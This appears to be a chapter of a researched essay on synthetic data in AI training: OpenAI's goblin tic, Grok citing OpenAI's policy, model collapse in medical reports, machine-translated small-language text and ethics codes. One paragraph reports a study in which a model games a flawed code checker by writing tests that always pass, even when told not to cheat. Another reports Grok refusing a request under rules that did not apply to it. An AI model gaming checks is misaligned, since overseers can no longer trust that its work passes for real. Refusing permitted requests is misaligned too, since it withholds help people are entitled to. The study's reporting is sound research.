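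In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request on the grounds that answering would break OpenAI's rules. xAI blamed ChatGPT text from the web that had ended up in Grok's training data.

### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Such increases can still leave a rare word rare, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

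The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user complained of seeing the words about once an hour. OpenAI then broke down ChatGPT's responses by "personality", a setting that lets users choose a style. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, its responses contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the rest of ChatGPT's.

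Nerdy's system prompt called for "playful use of language", which explains some of this. But the habit had also grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Using the same task matters because some tasks might invite both goblins and high scores. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature answers higher. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

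This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, so OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, but both rates grew by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower.

### From reward to training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop, which works like this:

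1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the favoured answers contain "goblin", so training makes the word more likely.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training, including those without the Nerdy prompt.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns to imitate the examples uses the word even more readily, and its answers may become examples in turn.

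As with the pictures that Midjourney's users picked, the selection had a goal that nobody had intended.

A simple calculation shows how much reuse could add to the habit. Suppose that half of each model's fine-tuning examples come from the previous model, and the other half mention creatures at a normal rate of 1. Each model learns the average rate of its examples, which the reward then multiplies by 1.5. Without reuse, every model would have a rate of 1.5. With reuse, the first three models have rates of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2, and later models approach 3. If the developers remove the reward when the rate is about 3 but keep reusing outputs, the next three models have rates of 2, 1.5 and 1.25. The developers would also have to clean the examples to remove the habit quickly.

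OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. It had already retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which those words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

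OpenAI resorted to an instruction to keep goblins out of its coding tool, Codex. In the tool's published prompt, the company twice told GPT-5.5 not to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The instruction suppresses the words without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

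### How much did the reuse matter?

OpenAI has good evidence that the reward favoured the words, that the habit grew outside the Nerdy setting, and that the words were in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It has not published a measurement of how much the reused outputs added to the habit. The feedback loop could explain GPT-5.5's extra goblins, but the same reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly. The repair can't be used to separate the two causes, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data. To measure the effect of reuse, OpenAI would need to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether their fine-tuning data included the creature answers. Outsiders cannot run this test without OpenAI's data.

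There is some independent evidence about how such a habit spreads between prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on answers that always included the word "goblin". All the training examples had the same system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and the researchers then tested the models with that prompt and with others. In a second version, they mixed in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt:

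| Model | Training data | Goblin rate, training prompt | Goblin rate, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblin answers only | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Original model's answers added | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblin answers only | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model's answers added | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The habit spread widely unless the researchers added the original model's answers. Here, reused outputs limited the spread because they came from a model that did not yet have the habit.

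The goblin habit spread much less to other prompts when Zhao and colleagues trained with a "playful mentor" prompt than with a helpful assistant prompt. The goblin rate with the playful prompt was 62 percentage points higher than the average with other prompts, compared with gaps of 17 and 10 points for the helpful assistant. The researchers propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that a habit spreads further if the training prompt is close to that default. In tests of 15 training prompts and four habits, a habit tended to stay more confined to its training prompt the further that prompt was from the default (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

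This broadly fits OpenAI's figures. Nerdy responses still had far more goblins than others, so most of the habit stayed with the persona. It also suggests why reuse might matter. If Nerdy-style answers were reused as fine-tuning examples without the Nerdy prompt, the model would have learned the word in the setting from which habits spread most. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI does not say which prompts accompanied the reused answers, and Zhao's team taught the habit by imitation instead of with a reward.

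Other doubts concern where the goblins came from. OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, finds this reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed to old Unix and debugging slang, in which "gremlins" is a joking name for messy problems. Both suggestions are compatible with OpenAI's account, because a reward can only reinforce words the model already sometimes writes, and the model presumably learned those words from people.

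### What a harmless habit can reveal

The goblins caused users little trouble beyond some irritation and an occasional odd sentence in a serious answer. They are useful evidence because an unusual word is easy to trace. OpenAI could count it in responses, compare its frequency across personalities and search for it in the training data. A slight tendency to flatter users or to sound too certain could spread in the same way, but searching for a single word would not find it.

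More harmful habits can also spread from one prompt to another. Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed automatic checker, which the model could fool by writing its own test that always passed. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers with the prompt used in training and in 53.6% with a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour under the default prompt cut cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

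OpenAI could have foreseen that rewarding playfulness would encourage some verbal tic, but hardly that the tic would be mentioning goblins. Its spread beyond the Nerdy prompt was harder to anticipate. Routine word counts for each new version could catch such growth early, and a count did in November 2025, but only because one researcher had suggested which words to include.

### Grok cites another company's rules

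A few days after Grok's wide release, the security tester Jax Winterbourne posted a screenshot of it refusing a request, saying the request went "against OpenAI's use case policy" (Creative Collaboration, *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir*, 2023). Other users asked whether xAI had copied OpenAI's work.

Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in its training data. The Hindu quotes him as saying that this was "a huge surprise to us when we first noticed it". In the full statement, which the Daily Dot published, he also said that the problem was very rare, that future versions would not have it, and that xAI had used no OpenAI code.

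The mistake had practical consequences for users. Grok could refuse a request under rules that did not apply to it. In another screenshot reported by the Daily Dot, a Grok reply directed a user to email OpenAI's support team about problems with its answers. Anyone who followed this advice would have reported the fault to the wrong company, and xAI would not have heard about it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, doubted that scraped web pages alone were responsible. He suspected that xAI had fine-tuned Grok on a dataset containing ChatGPT's answers, as Creative Collaboration reports. Both explanations involve training on OpenAI's outputs, but in the second, xAI would have chosen the dataset and could have checked it.

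Musk's later testimony makes deliberate copying more plausible. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. TechRound reports that he used the word "partly" in court and claimed that AI companies generally distil one another's models. His admission was general and came more than two years after the first Grok cited OpenAI's policy, so it does not establish how Grok learned to do that.

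On either explanation, xAI could have foreseen the problem. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and its refusals often named OpenAI. xAI could easily have checked by searching the training data for that name or asking Grok a few questions about its maker.

### Why models give the wrong name

A year later, DeepSeek V3 had the same problem. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* describes tests by the news site TechCrunch in which V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. When asked how to use DeepSeek's API, the interface that lets other software use the model, it gave instructions for OpenAI's, so a programmer who followed them would have written code for the wrong service. Neowin reports that the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times which model it was, and five of the answers were ChatGPT. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its web data contained many answers from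 OpenAI's models, which may explain the error.

But a wrong name does not prove that one company copied another. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of such mistakes, attributes them to hallucination, the tendency of models to make false statements fluently. Hallucination alone does not explain why the false name is so often ChatGPT. A likely reason is that people write about ChatGPT so often. The pretraining text of OLMo 3, an open American model, mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. A model that predicts what an AI assistant would call itself will therefore tend to answer "ChatGPT" unless its developers teach it another name.

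A model can even infer another model's name from that model's writing style. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 1,000 of Claude's answers to everyday questions, after removing the names of models and companies. OLMo 3 then called itself Claude in 53% of its answers to questions about its identity, compared with 3% after fine-tuning on human answers. In two of three other models, rewriting Claude's answers in "caveman" English before training removed nearly all of the effect. The models had apparently learned to associate Claude's style with its name from their pretraining text. Deleting every mention of OpenAI from Grok's training data might therefore not have been enough.

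The mistakes also occur between companies with no obvious reason to copy each other. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini Pro claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu when users asked in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself DeepSeek, also in Chinese.

Recent models are better at naming their makers. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They named the right family but could not identify their version. Developers can train a model to give the right name whatever text it learned from, so a correct answer is no better evidence of a model's origins than a wrong one.

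## How the effects reach people: medical data, small languages and the open web

Grok directed a user to OpenAI's support team, apparently because another model's text had entered its training data and changed its answers. The user was misled, but the harm was trivial. Serious downstream harm, meaning harm to people who use or are affected by a model trained on synthetic data, would require the same chain of events: model output enters the training data, it makes the next model worse, people rely on that model, and someone is harmed as a result.

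The early links have much better evidence than the last one. In the table, "shown" means somebody has observed the link, "plausible" means the evidence comes from a related setting, and "untested" means there is no direct evidence.

| Link | Medicine | Small languages | The open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output enters training data | Plausible | Shown | Shown |
| It makes the next model worse | Shown, but only in an extreme laboratory loop | Plausible | Plausible |
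| People rely on the worse model | Untested | Plausible | Plausible |
| Somebody is harmed | Untested | Untested | Untested, except for trivial cases like Grok's |

### An experiment with medical records

Hospitals already use models to write parts of many patients' records. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report that 31.5% of American hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start soon. They imagine a patient with a small pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) whose AI-assisted X-ray reports repeatedly read "no acute findings". A later model trained on these reports would learn to classify such an X-ray as normal. They did not measure how much AI-written text medical training sets contain today, so it is plausible but not shown that such reports are affecting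 later models.

The researchers tested what would happen if such a loop ran with nobody checking the text. This was a laboratory experiment on models, and no doctor used the output to treat anyone, so it does not document injuries to patients.

In the largest test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports by radiologists at an American hospital. They used the model to generate the same number of synthetic reports, then fine-tuned the next model only on those. They repeated this until they had four generations trained on synthetic reports. Each generation started from the original GPT-2 weights, so the decline must have come from the data rather than prolonged training.

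The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. The sampled reports from the fourth generation still mentioned pneumonia, an enlarged heart and effusion (fluid around the lungs), but never a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

Random sampling alone can hardly explain such a fast loss. If it were the only cause, something that occurs 100 times in the original data would almost certainly last nine generations, and fractures presumably occurred far more often than that in 216,307 reports. In a smaller version of the experiment, the last model's perplexity on its own reports was 1.08, meaning it gave each successive token a probability of about 93%. The software was probably favouring likely words very strongly, much as beam search did in the OPT-125m experiment. A hospital system with other settings might lose rare findings much more slowly.

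Another loop used 1,000 records of patients with glaucoma, an eye disease, and a much larger model, Qwen3-8B. This time the vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words because the model added irrelevant ones. A developer who monitored only vocabulary size would have mistaken this for an improvement, but terms for the different types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent.

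The researchers also tested instructions for patients leaving intensive care. Useful content, such as how to take a medicine or when to seek emergency help, fell from 7.9 to 1.2 items per 1,000 words.

### False reassurance

In a study by He and colleagues, training on real X-rays did not stop a model's reports from becoming repetitive. Each generation of the model learned to write reports from 9,781 chest X-rays, using reports written by the previous generation as examples. By the fourth generation, the model wrote much the same report whatever the image showed, and under 1% of its reports were unique, compared with 96% at the start.

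The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray shows a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The model detected 83% of effusions at first and almost none at the end. The danger came from omissions, since the model did not invent more findings than before. Omissions are also harder for a busy doctor to notice than an invented disease, because nothing in the text prompts a second look.

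Some of the figures conflict. Detection of pneumothorax falls from 82% to 30% in one place, but in another the share of X-rays on which the model reports a pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. The model also classes 95.2% of the X-rays as normal, which should rule out a pneumothorax. The software that read the reports may have counted "no pneumothorax" as a finding, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether the 40.3% is a share of all reports or only of those on abnormal X-rays. The overall decline is too large for these problems to explain, but they make the individual percentages less reliable.

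Two doctors then edited 100 discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, until each was medically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one version from each of four model generations. The doctors changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation and an average of 87.6% from the last two.

The first figure matters as much as the last, because a hospital would not be keen to use a model that needs over half its text rewritten before any loop begins. The researchers' test doesn't establish their conclusion that human review would fail in practice because the text stays fluent and doctors are short of time. The doctors in the test were asked to edit carefully, and they found a great deal to correct. Nobody measured whether a doctor with two minutes per patient would do the same, which is the question that matters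 for safety.

### Which remedies worked

He and colleagues tried adding real reports to each generation, adding more synthetic ones, and filtering. The table shows how well the fourth-generation GPT-2 models predicted real X-ray reports. The first model's perplexity was about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic reports | 212 |
| Synthetic reports only, growing to 25,000 | 347 |
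| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding more synthetic text made the results worse. Adding real reports helped greatly, and most of the improvement in predicting radiologists' reports came from raising the share of real data to 25%. The researchers still recommend at least 50% to 75%, and their other results support this. With 25% real data, the model predicted radiologists' reports fairly well, but the reports it wrote contained only 43 different words, too few to name most diseases.

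The filter kept the synthetic reports most like real ones and favored the most unusual real reports to preserve rare cases. With the same 25% share of real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93, which is still useless for medicine. The filter worked better for synthetic X-ray images, where 25% real data with the filter gave nearly the same image quality as 50% without it.

Synthetic images could also affect diagnosis directly. The researchers trained one classifier on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on 500 real X-rays. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked an X-ray showing a condition above one without it. The classifier trained on synthetic images scored 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance.

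*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) proposes a stricter safeguard. Hospitals would cryptographically watermark every AI-assisted entry and keep doctor-verified records for training in physically separate archives. The case for this is theoretical and not backed by an experiment. An archive would also need a steady supply of new verified records, or the models trained on it would lack information about new diseases and treatments.

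Developers of medical models can foresee this kind of loss, because research on model collapse had predicted that rare items would disappear first. The loss is also easier to test for in medicine than in most fields, because the rare findings that a doctor must not miss have names. A hospital can list them and test each new model on every one.

### Why small languages are more exposed

Translation programs are language models too, so training on their output means training on synthetic data. This output can make up a much larger share of the text in a small language. A thousand machine-translated pages would make up half the text in a language that already had a thousand pages online, but only about 0.1% in a language that already had a million.

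The formula for strong model collapse gives a rough idea of the consequences. In the earlier regression example, a 1% share of synthetic data mattered as much as the shortage of data only once there were 100,000 observations. With a 30% share of the same quality, this happens at about 110 observations. Language models aren't regressions, but the example shows why bad data can harm a small language even when there is little data overall.

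*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) counted how many languages each of 6.4 billion sentences appeared in. The sentences were in 90 languages and came from pages that Common Crawl had collected between December 2017 and February 2020. Those that appeared in many languages were probably translated by machine, since few people would pay for a human translation of a web page into a dozen languages and a program can do it almost for free. Translations of sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than translations of sentences that appeared in only two.

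Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. The researchers conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages. They inferred this from the quality and number of the translations, without labelling individual pages as human or machine. They also could not calculate the share of sentences with a translation in the 36 smallest languages, where it would matter most.

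The study's best-known number, 57.1%, is the share of translated sentences that exist in three or more languages. It is easy to mistake for the share of the web that is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of English sentences had any translation.

The choice of what to translate is also a problem. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share classed as conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% among sentences that appeared in two languages to 40.1% among those in eight or more. When Thompson and colleagues searched for some of these sentences online, most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, probably published for advertising revenue. A small language can therefore gain a good deal of text, little of which its speakers would have chosen to write.

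Translation software has improved since these crawls, but old pages stay online and in archived datasets. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the Yiddish pages in mC4, a public training dataset in 101 languages based on Common Crawl. Only 42.2% were high-quality pages from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. A developer who read only the dataset's description would have believed that it contained 0.3 billion words of Yiddish.

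### Wikipedias with almost no editors

Wikipedia influences models more than its size suggests because, as Thompson and colleagues note, developers usually repeat high-quality sources several times in their training data. This makes sense for the large editions, but for a small-language edition it can mean repeating its errors.

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that people who did not speak the language had filled much of its Wikipedia using machine translation. Eurac Research's *Greenland* recounts how Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found many pages that looked like Greenlandic to outsiders but were unreadable or wrong. These pages contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd statements.

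Wikimedia's Language Committee decided on September 12, 2025, to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia, mainly because too few people maintained it, according to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and a single active administrator had to find and delete the nonsense. The committee also thought the site risked harming the language. It moved the remaining content to an incubator, where a future community could resume work on it. The closure can't remove the pages from datasets that developers have already downloaded.

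Larger communities can check machine-generated additions. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes an organisation called OKA that pays translators and automates most of their work with language models. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked some of the translations and found one that cited a specific page of a book for the origins of a French noble family, but the page did not mention the family. An error like this can survive for years if nobody checks the source.

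Greenlandic may be an extreme case, but machine involvement is common elsewhere. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles because a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool had created them, or because most of their recent editors were bots. The share was 7% or less in most European editions. The flag doesn't measure quality, since a careful speaker may have corrected the machine's draft.

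No published experiment has traced a mistake from the Greenlandic Wikipedia into a particular model and from there to a person. Harm to the site's readers is easier to establish, but it came from errors on the pages themselves and did not depend on training a model on the text.

### What speakers and developers have done

Filtering out machine translation works least well in languages with little text, where it is needed most. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject or one translation program often fail on others, particularly in these languages. Translation quality in them varies so much that there is no consistent sign of machine translation to look for.

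Katz and colleagues instead chose their sources by hand. They built a Yiddish dataset of 915 million words, about 720 million of them from some 12,000 scanned books at the Yiddish Book Center and most of the rest from two discussion forums. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on this dataset, adding some English to preserve the model's other skills. The training took about 207 hours on a single processor. The resulting model beat open models of similar size across their tests, and its Yiddish sounded less like German.

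That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of cleaner text from the benefit of having more Yiddish text. It does show that training data for a language with about a million speakers doesn't have to come from a web crawl. But Yiddish has an unusually rich printed literature, which people had spent years collecting and scanning. The method would be harder to apply to a language with few books.

Other speakers want control over the technology itself. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) describes developers across Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, who are building tools for the Inuktitut language. They argue that the technology must stay community-owned to guard against malicious uses of AI. Community ownership also helps data quality, because fluent speakers can recognise nonsense that a distant company's filter would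 accept.

Developers could have foreseen the problem, since by January 2024 they had published evidence that machine translation made up most of the translated text in small languages. A fluent speaker could also have found the problem by reading a sample of pages, but it seems that for many languages nobody asked one to do so.

### Six fears about the open web

English has plenty of human text, so any effect on it should be weaker and harder to see. Dolezal and colleagues looked for one in pages published between August 2022 and May 2025. They drew monthly samples of pages from the Internet Archive and used the oldest archived copy of each. They kept only English text and ran each page's longest paragraph, if it had at least 100 words, through Pangram's commercial AI-text detector. By the first half of 2025, up to 35% of new websites in a month were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost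 none before ChatGPT.

The researchers then tested six common fears about this change. They asked 853 American adults whether they agreed with them, usually showing each person only some of the six. For each fear, they also chose a feature of the sampled pages to measure and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text from month to month. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always moved together, and −1 that they always moved in opposite directions.

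| Feared effect | People who agreed | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI text | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | 75.1% | Share of claims that people found to be false | −0.19 | No |
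| Articles stop linking to sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Texts get longer but contain less | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | No |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap in short letter sequences | 0.24 | No |

The two supported effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since both would pass a stricter test that corrects for checking six possible effects. But much else changed on the web between 2022 and 2025, and a correlation over time can't show which change was responsible. Comparing pages directly is more convincing. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages, and their average score for positive tone was 0.70, compared with 0.34.

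Even so, the similarity scores were only 0.070 and 0.053, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning, so two typical AI pages still had very little in common. The comparison also did not control for the type of page, so AI pages might be more cheerful because companies use AI mostly for advertisements, which tend to be cheerful.

"No" in the table means that the study found no clear evidence of an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on style. The test of false statements was even less sensitive. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, so the test covered fewer than eight articles per month, too few to detect a modest rise in falsehoods.

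Dolezal and colleagues suggest that a web full of similar, cheerful text could push dissenting views aside. They measured the pages themselves, but did not test how the pages affect readers' opinions or train a model on them. They expect the narrower range of ideas to affect pretraining more than the later stages of training, for which developers mostly produce new data.

A developer could have predicted the cheerful tone, because chatbots were known for it, but it was harder to predict which of the other fears would come true. Most of the Americans in the survey expected all six.

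### Does the loss of rare text harm minorities most?

In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that recursive training harms minorities. They reason that it removes rare text, that the speech and needs of minorities are rare in the data, and that minorities then have to live with a model that serves them badly. This is a position paper, which draws on other people's evidence and reports no new experiments. Each step of the argument has some support and at least one serious objection.

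Laboratory experiments that repeatedly train models on AI-generated data support the claim that rare text disappears. But the fastest losses occurred when new data replaced the old, and real developers usually keep their old data. Jarvis and colleagues concede that catastrophic failures often come from this unrealistic set-up, and they expect models to become narrow rather than incoherent.

The standard remedy of keeping older data protects large languages better than small ones, because older text in small languages can be poor to begin with. An archive of English from before 2022 is nearly all human writing, but less than half of the Yiddish in the mC4 dataset was good Yiddish even before then.

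Some linguistic variety may be lost even without repeated training on AI-generated text. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), another position paper, argues that multilingual models favour likely words and constructions simply because they learn to predict the next word. Guo, Shang and colleagues' experiment fits this view, since much of the variety disappeared in the first step from human to machine writing.

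Small languages and dialects are clearly rare in training data, since their words are themselves rare. It is less clear that this is true of many other minorities. A wheelchair user who asks about train stations uses ordinary English words, and a model may answer well even if its training data contained few such questions. Much of the rare text is also spam and misspellings, and losing it would not matter. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that a community may dominate one dataset and be marginal in another.

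A developer who protects only rare groups can miss the decline of a common one. In the medical experiment, the share of women in synthetic chest X-rays fell from 47% to 31% over four generations. Women were nearly half the original patients, so no rare group was disappearing. Instead, an existing imbalance grew, as it did for the occupations in Proskurina and colleagues' biographies. When half the training data was real, the share of women stayed at about 47%.

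Cleaning the data can also cause harm. Jarvis and colleagues warn that a filter may remove unusual but genuine language, such as a slur that a community has reclaimed, while letting fluent machine text through. They also cite an estimate that paying people for the text in a training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. A community that cannot afford this may turn to synthetic text and contaminate its own data. The Yiddish project suggests a cheaper option, but only for communities whose writing has already been preserved.

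**People depend on the resulting model.** This step has the least evidence. Many speakers of small languages also speak a larger one and can use a chatbot in that language instead. The Greenlandic Wikipedia had hardly any Greenlandic contributors, and the Language Committee noted that people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project, so probably few of them relied on it. Switching to Danish or English avoids the bad model, but it also means that people write less in their own language, which leaves even less human text for training the next model.

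Machine translation can also benefit the same communities. Dolezal and colleagues include bringing knowledge to speakers of underserved languages among the good uses of AI text. An imperfect article about a disease may be better than none, as long as the reader can tell that a machine wrote it and the mistakes aren't dangerous.

Dependence is strongest when the person affected doesn't choose the model. A patient has no say in which software drafts an X-ray report, may never learn that software was involved, and can't easily tell when "no acute findings" is wrong. For someone with a rare disease, all three steps of the argument could hold at once. To check, a hospital would have to record how often successive versions of its software miss each rare condition and what happens to the patients whose conditions are missed.

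## What professional codes of conduct say about responsibility

Suppose a hospital finds that its software misses fractures because it was trained on an earlier model's reports, which had left them out. One company built the earlier model, another trained the new one, and the hospital supplied the reports. None of them intended the harm, and perhaps none foresaw it. It would be hard to decide who should have prevented it and who should now repair it.

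Professional bodies address such questions in codes of conduct, which set rules for their members' work but are not laws. The best-known code in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals. ACM tells professionals to repair harm they did not intend and to keep reassessing any system whose risks they cannot predict. These duties apply to many of the effects of synthetic data, although ACM wrote them before such data became common in language model training.

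### Unintended harm in the ACM Code

ACM (2018) adopted its current *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* to replace a version from 1992. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, explained in an introduction that computing can now affect people's lives in ways that nobody intended or could predict.

Under Principle 1.2, professionals should avoid harm, which ACM defines as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. A missed diagnosis clearly fits this definition, but an unwanted goblin in a chatbot's answer hardly does. When harm is unintended, "those responsible are obliged to undo or mitigate" it as much as possible. ACM does not explicitly limit this duty to harm they could have foreseen. The quoted sentence is specifically about well-meaning work that goes wrong, so it would have little purpose if good intentions and surprise cancelled the duty. This weakens the argument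 a developer could make that "those responsible" already excludes people who could not have known.

Under the same principle, professionals should prevent harm by following generally accepted best practices and carefully analysing the "emergent properties of systems", meaning properties that appear only when the parts interact. The gradual errors of a training loop are a good example. According to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, the drafters also added a reference to principle 3.7 to encourage deeper analysis of emergent systems such as machine learning.

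Under Principle 2.5, computing professionals should evaluate computer systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed".

People can disagree about what counts as an evolving system under this rule. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so on a narrow reading the model does not evolve. But its outputs may help to train the successor that replaces it in the same product. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout the goblin episode, for example, used several models under one name. A broader reading, which treats successive models as one evolving system, suits the rule's purpose better. It would require developers to compare each new model with much older ones as well as with its predecessor.

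Principle 3.7 applies to organisations whose systems have become part of society's infrastructure, for example in healthcare or education. Their leaders must monitor how widely people use these systems, because their responsibilities may change as use grows. If no suitable standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to make sure somebody develops them.

That last duty is important for synthetic data because developers cannot follow best practices that do not exist. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed specialists in responsible AI, hoping to collect guidance on using such data, but found that concrete best practices had yet to emerge.

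One of ACM's fictional case studies shows how ACM expects people to treat small errors. Quinn, a medical researcher, builds a tool that links anonymous genetic results, diagnoses and social media posts. A bug sometimes merges several people's records into one. The team gives the bug low priority because they already expected some false matches and the bug adds only a few. ACM suggests in its analysis that the team must still fix the inaccuracies, and adds that they must consider future risks. Developers of language models face the same temptation to give errors low priority when a new model's error rate rises only slightly.

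### Which codes cover the quality and origin of data

Four other codes are relevant to people who build language models. IEEE, a large association of engineers, has a short code that covers all kinds of technology. It was last revised after a consultation of members that ended in April 2020 (Russell, *Proposed IEEE Code of Ethics Revisions*). The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, usually called the Software Engineering Code, was written jointly with ACM and dates from 1999. BCS (2022), the British institute for IT, sets rules for its members. The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) apply to anyone who develops or deploys models or algorithms, whatever their job title, so they arguably apply to people who train language models.

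| Code | Duties about data quality or origin | Duties about harm that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2018 | Ensure that personal information is accurate, and understand where it came from | Undo or mitigate the harm, and reassess unpredictable systems |
| IEEE, 2020 | None, except to base claims honestly on the available data | Disclose dangers promptly and correct errors |
| Software Engineering Code, 1999 | Use only accurate data, and watch for outdated or flawed data | Approve software only with good reason to believe it is safe, and detect, correct and report errors |
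| BCS, 2022 | None | Avoid injuring others through negligent action or inaction |
| American Statistical Association, 2022 | Understand the data's origins, revisions and fitness for use, and communicate known biases | Correct errors, tell people who rely on the results, and check models over time |

None of the five codes mentions synthetic data. The ACM code mentions provenance, meaning where data came from and what has happened to them since, only in its principle on privacy. That principle still covers some of the cases described earlier. An X-ray report about a real patient is personal information even if a model wrote it, so a hospital must ensure that it is accurate. The principle does not apply to a made-up story for children, because the story is not personal information.

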